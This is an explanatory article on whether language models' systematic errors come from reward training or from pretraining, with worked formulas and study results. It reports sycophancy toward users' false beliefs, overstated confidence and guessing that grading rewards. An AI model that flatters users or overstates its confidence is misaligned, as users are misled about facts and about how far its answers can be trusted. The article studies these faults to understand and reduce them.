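# Do rewards or pretraining cause a language model's systematic errors? How researchers tell

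## Systematic errors and the stages of training that could cause them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then train it further to work as an assistant. Some of the mistakes these models make are systematic, meaning that they tend in one direction. For example, models overstate their confidence, hedge, shift their answers toward an irrelevant number in the question, or agree with the user. Researchers have two main explanations for these errors. The later training may have rewarded them, or the model may have learned them from the original text, before it received any rewards.

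A language model can report more confidence than its accuracy justifies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six companies, OpenAI's model reported a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and got about 82% of its answers right. Several stages of training could have caused this gap. Raters may have preferred answers that sounded sure, the model's pretraining text may contain few admissions of doubt, or the example answers it was trained to copy may have sounded assured. The gap could also come from the measurement, since asking a model how sure it is may be a poor way to measure its confidence.

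### Systematic and random error

Plenty of mistakes need no explanation of this kind, because they are scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to give one particular wrong answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Averaging many attempts reduces the variance but not the bias.

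Bias in their sense concerns one question at a time. Here, "systematic error" means a bias that keeps the same direction across many questions, which is a bit stronger. For example, a model has a systematic error if its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy in both history and chemistry. Always naming the same wrong capital for one country doesn't qualify, because that mistake, though consistent, shares no direction with the model's other mistakes.

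Asking a model the same question again often fails to reveal a confident error. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected false answers that tuned models had assigned a probability of at least 0.95, then drew ten new answers to each question. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the same false answer.

Models also differ in whether they overstate or understate their confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a test in which models had to name the author of a text and say how sure they were. Anthropic's Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. A theory that every language model must be overconfident would not fit the Claude results.

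### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that is right only half the time can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 50%.

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

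ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Say a model answers 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 75% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.14. The middle row adds to it even though the model is *under*confident there, so ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy does. This model's average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 11 percentage points overall.

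*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also warns that ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, and that a model can push it toward zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. In this example, the model would state 70% on all 100 questions, which wouldn't help the user decide which answers to trust. The paper also distinguishes three things called confidence: the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behavior such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another, which confuses much of the argument about causes.

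### What each stage of training teaches

The sequence of training stages is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI has released the data and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages of the same kind. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) come next. A model is called a base model before these last three stages and a tuned model after at least one of them. The distinction is not entirely clean, because Olmo's developers deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in one of the earlier stages. Their base model had therefore already been trained on some assistant-like text.

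During **pretraining**, the model reads a passage, assigns probabilities to the next token, and receives a penalty that is larger the less probability it gave the actual next token. Nobody scores its answers as good or bad. This penalty seems to favor calibration, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model gives its most probable answer a 70% chance across a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would lower the penalty. If that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. The explanation assumes that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, though nearly all the base models tested were well calibrated when they answered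 without reasoning first.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the text contained no errors. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so if the text mentions someone's birthday only once, a model can't infer it from the rest of the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

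The model learns to place the words "95% sure" as it does any other tokens, roughly where writers place them. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models on one multiple-choice benchmark. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.04 and 0.10 when measured on the probabilities of the answer letters, but between 0.17 and 0.52 when the same models were asked for a percentage. Stated confidence can therefore be badly calibrated before any tuning, even in models whose token probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

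**Supervised fine-tuning.** SFT uses the same penalty as pretraining, still with no reward, but the model now imitates example responses. If the writers of those examples answer everything in the same assured tone, including questions the model has learned nothing about, the model picks up that tone. It may not take many examples to cause an error. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about whether a human or an AI had written a news text to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's judgments improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were inverted on chat messages.

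**Preference tuning** starts with raters, or a judge model, choosing between two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often raters would prefer one response to the other. If raters like a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, the reward model scores confident responses higher. Further training pushes the language model toward high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

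Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal end point of this training in one line:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The formula multiplies the old probability of each possible response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β is the optimization pressure, and at β = 0 nothing changes. Suppose the starting model answers some question with "certainly" 30% of the time and "probably" 70% of the time, and the reward model scores "certainly" one point higher. The probability of "certainly" rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If it had started at 0.1%, β = 2 would raise it only to 0.7%.

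A response that the starting model never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward, and responses with equal rewards keep their old proportions. In a training sequence like Olmo 3's, the "base probability" is that of the model after SFT, so a bias learned from SFT's example answers would look like part of the base. Many papers attach β to the penalty and write exp(reward ÷ β), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, so a larger β means less pressure in those papers but always means more pressure here.

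**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** An automatic check replaces the raters and gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same as a mistake. Guessing therefore yields more reward on average than abstaining. The reward also doesn't depend on the stated confidence of 95%, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that no part of the objective specifically discourages confident mistakes.

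*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can still rise: unless something in the objective keeps outputs varied, an optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The models they examined without this extra training already had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3 on competition problems, so the training added to existing overconfidence.

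### The two explanations

The **reward-incentive explanation** of an error is that training rewarded distorted outputs more than undistorted ones. In the opening example, "95% sure" would have received a higher reward than "70% sure" on answers of the same quality, so training shifted the model toward overstating its confidence.

The **representational explanation** is that the error comes from what the model learned in pretraining, or from its architecture, and would appear without any reward for it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes latent bias, a pattern the model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, the form it takes in outputs. If a base model barely follows instructions, a latent bias might appear only after tuning. Failing to find an error in the base model is therefore weaker evidence that the reward caused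 it than it seems.

Both explanations are claims about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can test them by rewarding the distorted and undistorted outputs equally, changing nothing else, and checking whether the error remains. The result could be mixed, with a small version of the error remaining, because the reward formula multiplies a starting tendency by a reward. RLVR is hard to classify because it scores guessing above abstaining, which is an incentive in the strict sense, but doesn't score "95%" above "70%", so a rise in stated confidence under RLVR is a side effect.

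### Causes that are neither

Imitation of SFT examples already falls outside both definitions, as it involves no reward and comes after pretraining.

The chat format may also contribute to systematic errors. Tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template that marks the user's and assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense ran the tuned versions of their six models with and without this template. Tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident, on average, in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's.

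Huang and colleagues also hold that the weights matter more than the template, but their counts of near-certain errors don't support this very well. For LLaMA-3-8B, they found 18 in the base model and 108 in the tuned model on the same prompts without the template, and 637 in the tuned model with it. Most of the increase appears only with the template, although the template could hardly have this effect on a model that had never been trained with it.

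Two training runs on the same data can also produce models with different biases, because the random seed changes the order of the examples and some initial values. Itzhak and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning with three seeds to avoid treating chance differences as systematic.

Decoding settings also affect a model's output, because they govern how the program draws tokens from the probabilities. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two one-token answers from 60% and 40% to 69% and 31%. If researchers measure confidence by how often repeated samples agree, the model will then appear more confident, even though its weights haven't changed.

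Finally, the error may partly come from how researchers measure it. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), tuned models' stated confidence on a ten-option test was 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities implied. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that after SFT, probability-based measures tended toward overconfidence, while measures based on consistency among outputs tended toward underconfidence.

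The choice of questions can do the same. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems that it rated at least 50% likely to solve. It gave itself a 62% chance on average and solved 10%. But picking by high estimates also picks out the estimates that happen to be too high, so random misjudgment alone would produce some overconfidence in such a sample. (A gap of fifty points is a lot to blame on selection.)

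### Looking inside the model

Researchers often cannot tell these causes apart by looking only at a model's answers, so they also examine activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes at each token position. An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Laubrock could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a successful probe does not prove that the property influences behavior. Steering is a stronger test of that influence. Researchers average the activations on texts that show a behavior and subtract the average on texts that show its opposite. Adding the resulting direction to the activations while the model runs should strengthen the behavior,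 and subtracting it should weaken it. Steering sometimes fails, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the failures as signs that some properties do not lie along one straight direction.

### What the diagnosis changes in practice

Changing the reward is the obvious fix for an error that the reward encourages, but it can also reduce an error that existed before any reward training. A successful fix therefore does not by itself identify the cause. Damani and colleagues added a reward term that penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. On the questions they trained on, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 with this term and 0.37 with the plain right-or-wrong reward, at nearly the same accuracy. The base model's ECE, before training with either reward, was 0.53.

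Errors with other origins may call for other repairs. One is to correct the model's stated confidence after the fact, using a separate classifier. The classifier that Damani and colleagues trained reached an ECE of 0.07 on the same questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, where the changed reward reached 0.21. This method requires training and running a second large model. Changing the prompt is much simpler and requires no retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the model's own answer as if the user had supplied it, which lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they asked.

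For errors that come from pretraining, *The Magic Correlations* (2026) recommends better pretraining data over later correction, because it found that the match between confidence and performance in different subjects stayed largely the same through SFT. This option takes the most training time. Pretraining and its two follow-on stages took about 47 of the roughly 56 days needed to train Olmo 3's largest reasoning model, and all the tuning took about nine.

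## The case that rewards cause the errors

Researchers who attribute these errors to rewards usually describe three steps. Raters slightly prefer some feature of a response, such as agreement with the user, the reward model learns this preference from their choices, and further training strengthens it into a habit. This can happen even if no rater is badly biased and no developer wants a flattering model. Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, where researchers have checked each step separately.

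### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the first link. It used 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

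A model should agree with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France, so agreement isn't always an error. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other response, equally agreeable, or less agreeable.

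| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this preference for agreement is harmless, because users are sometimes right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The negative figure means that Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred pushback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that people generally reward flattery.

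That seems right, but the causal chain can still hold, because it requires only a slight bias in whichever dataset a developer uses. They also point out that raters who reward agreement for good reasons may still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. The answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that looks correct. They conjecture, but have not tested, that if the second reason matters, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do.

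### How a reward model learns the lean

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Inverting the formula gives the score difference between two responses as the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one over the other. If raters prefer the agreeing response 56% of the time, the odds are 56 to 44, and the agreeing response scores 0.24 points higher than the correcting one. A one-point difference corresponds to a 73% preference.

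Shapira and colleagues use this to define labeler bias. For a question that contains a false belief, the bias is the log odds that raters prefer a response that agrees with the belief to one that corrects it, averaged over all such pairs of responses. They prove that if the raters' choices fit the formula, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses. If the choices fit poorly, a small bias may not produce a gap, but a large enough one still does.

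An average of log odds can differ from a majority vote. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log odds is −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a higher reward on average. We therefore can't tell from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counts whether a reward model trained on those datasets would reward agreement or correction more.

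A more direct test is to score responses with a finished reward model. Sharma and colleagues used one that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared responses that endorsed them with responses that corrected them. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison with bare corrections somewhat favored the endorsements, because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a related reward model, while people had written the bare corrections. The result shows that a very persuasive falsehood can outscore a correction, but not that ordinary agreement usually does.

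None of this shows that the preference data caused the lean. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether it did by altering the data. They started from 71,600 pairs of responses, deleted those containing the format under study (lists or bold text), and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a few pairs in which a response with the format beat the same response without it, and trained again. They measured the effect on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in the format. An unbiased reward model would prefer the formatted version 50% of the time.

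| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

Adding at most about 500 pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. This is good evidence for the second link, since the researchers changed only the data. But the added pairs were an unusually clean signal. The two responses differed only in format, and the formatted one always won, whereas real raters weigh many features and often disagree. Tests on pairs that differ only in a suspected distortion are called reward-model probes, and researchers also use them to test for a preference for confident wording.

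### How optimization enlarges the lean

The third link is where Shapira and colleagues contribute most. They start from the formula for the ideal end point of preference tuning, in which each response's old probability grows by a factor of exp(β × reward) before rescaling. From this they derive exactly how much any behavior changes:

change in behavior = covariance(behavior, exp(β × reward)) ÷ average of exp(β × reward)

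Both the covariance and the average use responses from the model before preference tuning. For sycophancy, "behavior" is 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. If agreeing responses tend to have larger values of exp(β × reward) than the others, the covariance is positive and tuning increases agreement.

When optimization pressure is low, the result becomes simpler. If the starting model agrees with probability p, then

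change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

Only the last factor, the gap in mean reward, can be negative, so its sign determines the direction in which the model's behavior changes. Labeler bias creates that gap, so the raters' bias affects the model's behavior.

Suppose preference tuning begins directly from a base model that agrees with some false belief 20% of the time. Agreement earns one point more than correction, and β is 1. Each agreeing response then gets a factor of 2.72, and each correction a factor of 1. Agreement now has a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and correction a weight of 0.8, so the tuned model agrees 0.54 ÷ 1.34 = 40% of the time. (The low-pressure formula predicts 36%, which is close.)

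If the base model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward at the same pressure would have raised agreement to about 0.27%. The reward favors agreement equally in both cases, but only the model that already agreed more often ends up with a serious fault, because reward amplifies what the base model already does. The factor p × (1 − p) reflects this, since it is close to zero when a model almost never agrees or almost always does.

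A slight lean among raters can still have a large effect if the pressure, β, is high. With a preference of 56 to 44, the model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 24% of the time at β = 1, but 74% at β = 10. A β of 10 is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues ran direct preference optimization (DPO) with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, which corresponds to that value. Training can stop well short of the ideal end point, so 74% is better read as a limit than as a forecast. Still, a lean of only a few points among raters doesn't prove that the reward is harmless.

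More pressure doesn't always increase the error, because the exponential gives great weight to rare responses with very high rewards. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are brilliant and score 5. Agreement has the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.25. If agreement starts at 20% of responses, it rises to 21% at β = 0.5 but falls to 8% at β = 1, where most responses are brilliant corrections.

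### Tests on real reward models

To see how common the reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or the challenge "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Responses that corrected the user had the higher mean reward on most questions, but agreeing responses did on roughly 30% to 40%. The largest reward model did no better than the other two.

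They then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimization. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimization for reward. Sycophancy rose with N on questions where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others. Part of this result follows from the setup, because the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the responses, although the responses came from a different language model in each step. In a separate comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned model it came from.

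The 30% to 40% figure also has a weakness that the researchers acknowledge. A model told to support the user may write in a warmer or less hedged style, and the reward models may have scored that style. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment.

Results from Claude 2 are more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy increased during its reinforcement learning: giving feedback that matched the user's stated tastes, and repeating the user's mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often and adopted their suggested answers less often. The covariance formula allows for this because the sign of the covariance depends on the starting model's responses as well as the reward. The effect of training therefore can't be predicted from the reward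 model alone.

A cleaner causal test changes the reward and keeps the rest of the training fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a judge model in place of human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they used one grading rubric that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. They didn't ask for sycophancy in any rubric, but the one favoring supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views." They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small tuned model, with each rubric for 1,000 steps.

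For all 20 values, the model whose rubric rewarded the value ended up agreeing inappropriately more often than its counterpart, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps and grew to 2.95 points by the end, as the chain predicts. So a change in reward can cause sycophancy that nobody intended. But the researchers had searched for the values most likely to show the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, rewarding some raised inappropriate agreement and rewarding others lowered it.

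### A penalty that cancels the push

The theory also yields a repair. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average exp(β × reward) for agreeing ÷ average exp(β × reward) for correcting)

If this is negative, the penalty is zero. In the example where agreement rose from 20% to 40%, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. The correction thus removes the extra sycophancy. They prove that among all tuned models that agree no more often than the starting model, it gives the one closest to what ordinary tuning would have produced.

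The researchers have not trained a model with this penalty. Doing so would require a detector for agreement and a way to identify users who hold false beliefs, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty is also designed to leave the original 20% unchanged.

### Grading that makes guessing pay

Another version of the reward explanation doesn't depend on biased raters. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests create the same incentive to guess as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. This holds even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

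A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a wrong answer cost L points. A guess now earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

on average, which is above zero only if p > L ÷ (1 + L). That fraction is the confidence threshold: a model that maximizes its score answers above it and abstains below it. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. To get a chosen threshold t, set L = t ÷ (1 − t).

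*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers simply as right or wrong. It illustrates the consequences with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

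However, a benchmark score isn't a training reward, and a model doesn't learn from a test it takes after training. The proposed influence on training is indirect. Developers use the scores to choose data, algorithms and models to release, so methods that encourage guessing tend to stay in use. Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's summary of the work that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument is much stronger for RLVR, where the same scoring rule often serves as the reward, although that reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

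Kalai and colleagues also tried telling models how wrong answers would be scored. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% stated in the prompt. The models responded to the incentive by abstaining more at higher thresholds, but they didn't abstain enough. At 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

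The experiment also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the score, so a developer who looked only at the score would reject it. When the prompts stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the score at every threshold. This result supports the claim about which methods developers will adopt, but it provides little evidence about where the remaining overconfidence came from. Nobody retrained the models, so their weights already reflected both pretraining and earlier rewards.

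### Did the reward begin the error?

A reward can favor an error that the model already made. In the worked example, the reward doubled agreement from 20% to 40%, but the model would still have agreed 20% of the time if both kinds of response had earned equal rewards. Shapira and colleagues write that optimization "can amplify but does not create" such biases, and they conclude that the source must be the learned reward. Their formula doesn't quite support this, since it requires a starting model that already agrees some of the time. Their measurements of the reward gap don't show how often the starting model agrees, because they had to instruct a model to agree to get enough agreeing responses.

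Most of the experiments began with models that already showed the error. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and inferred that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used bold text and lists heavily before their own DPO training increased both. Meta's earlier preference tuning of that model may have caused the heavy use.

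Their reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time after they deleted every bold example from the data. Developers commonly build reward models from language models, and the researchers had built this one from the same Llama model, so it may have inherited the preference. In that case, the bias passed from the language model to the reward rather than the other way round. Bold text may also resemble something else that the remaining data rewarded. DPO with this reward model still increased the use of bold and lists, even though the reward model was almost neutral on lists.

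The rubric experiment has a similar limit. Llama models trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time. Rubrics that rewarded the chosen values raised that rate by two percentage points, and rubrics that rewarded the opposite lowered it by only one. Most of the sycophancy therefore had another source. That source could again have been an earlier reward, because the experiment started from a tuned model.

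Defenders of the reward explanation can reply, as Sharma and colleagues argue, that reinforcement learning should have removed sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it. Even if raters preferred correction by only 56 to 44, tuning at β = 10 could reduce agreement from 20% to about 2%. If an error survives such tuning, the reward probably did little to discourage it. But the error would also survive if the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

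How much an error's origin matters depends on how rare the error was at first. Raising agreement from 0.1% to 40% at β = 1 would take a reward advantage of 6.5 points, which means raters would have to prefer the error by about 665 to 1. At β = 10 it would take only 0.65 points, which means raters would have to prefer the error just 66% of the time. A developer could then turn a tendency that hardly anyone would notice in the base model into a common fault. Blaming pretraining for that fault would be pedantic, but blaming it for an error that the base model already makes one time in five would not.

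## The case that pretraining causes the errors

If a reward mainly strengthens tendencies that a model already has, the model's errors may come from pretraining. The strongest version of this view is that pretraining determines which errors a model will make, and tuning only makes them more or less pronounced. If that is right, two models built on the same base model should make similar errors even if their developers tuned them on different data, and two models tuned on the same data should make different errors if their base models differ.

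### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that each model's developers had used. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's data, Flan, pairs single instructions with answers and covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave twelve models.

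They then measured 32 cognitive biases, errors of judgment that psychologists have documented in people. Each test compares a model's answers to two nearly identical prompts. In the anchoring test, the neutral prompt asks what percentage of some resource to allocate, while the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people. The table gives average scores for four of the biases.

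| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the wording of a choice changes the answer) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (accepting valid arguments more readily if they are believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

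For the first three biases, scores changed little with the instruction data and more with the base model. On belief bias, all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it. The endowment effect is a counterexample, because OLMo's score depended heavily on the instruction data.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which way of grouping the models put similar ones together. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

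silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score of 0 means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other. When the researchers grouped the models by base model, the average distance was 1.18 within groups and 1.33 between them, so models that shared a base model were about 11% closer to each other. Models that shared instruction data were only about 4% closer.

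| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per test scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per test scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

An algorithm that looked for two groups without labels did no better than grouping by base model, and at the level of scenarios it found almost the same groups.

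The last column shows a replication on six models that other developers had finetuned from Llama 2 or Mistral on either Tulu-2 or another dataset, ShareGPT. The pattern is the same, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by base model would be the best one by luck 10% of the time.

All these scores are low. Even grouping by base model leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. Some of that variation is noise from the random seeds. For example, three T5 models trained on the same Flan data scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect.

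The training method may also have exaggerated the base model's influence. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices limit how much the instruction data can change a model. The original Flan-T5, which Google had fine-tuned in full, scored 0.50 on belief bias, while the versions that the researchers trained on Flan averaged 0.10. The replication partly answers this objection because it used Llama 2 and Mistral models that their developers had fine-tuned in full.

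The controlled experiment varied only the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it is decent evidence that instruction data isn't the main source of these biases. Because it never varied a reward, it doesn't show whether preference tuning would have overridden the base model.

### Stronger biases after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, seems to point the other way. It compared base models with their tuned versions and mostly found stronger biases after tuning. One test measured the certainty effect, the tendency to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. OpenAI's base model DaVinci had a bias score of 0.00. DaVinci-002, which had instruction tuning, scored 0.24, and DaVinci-003, which also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),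 scored 0.67. Mistral-7B rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning alone. Results were less consistent for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between two others.

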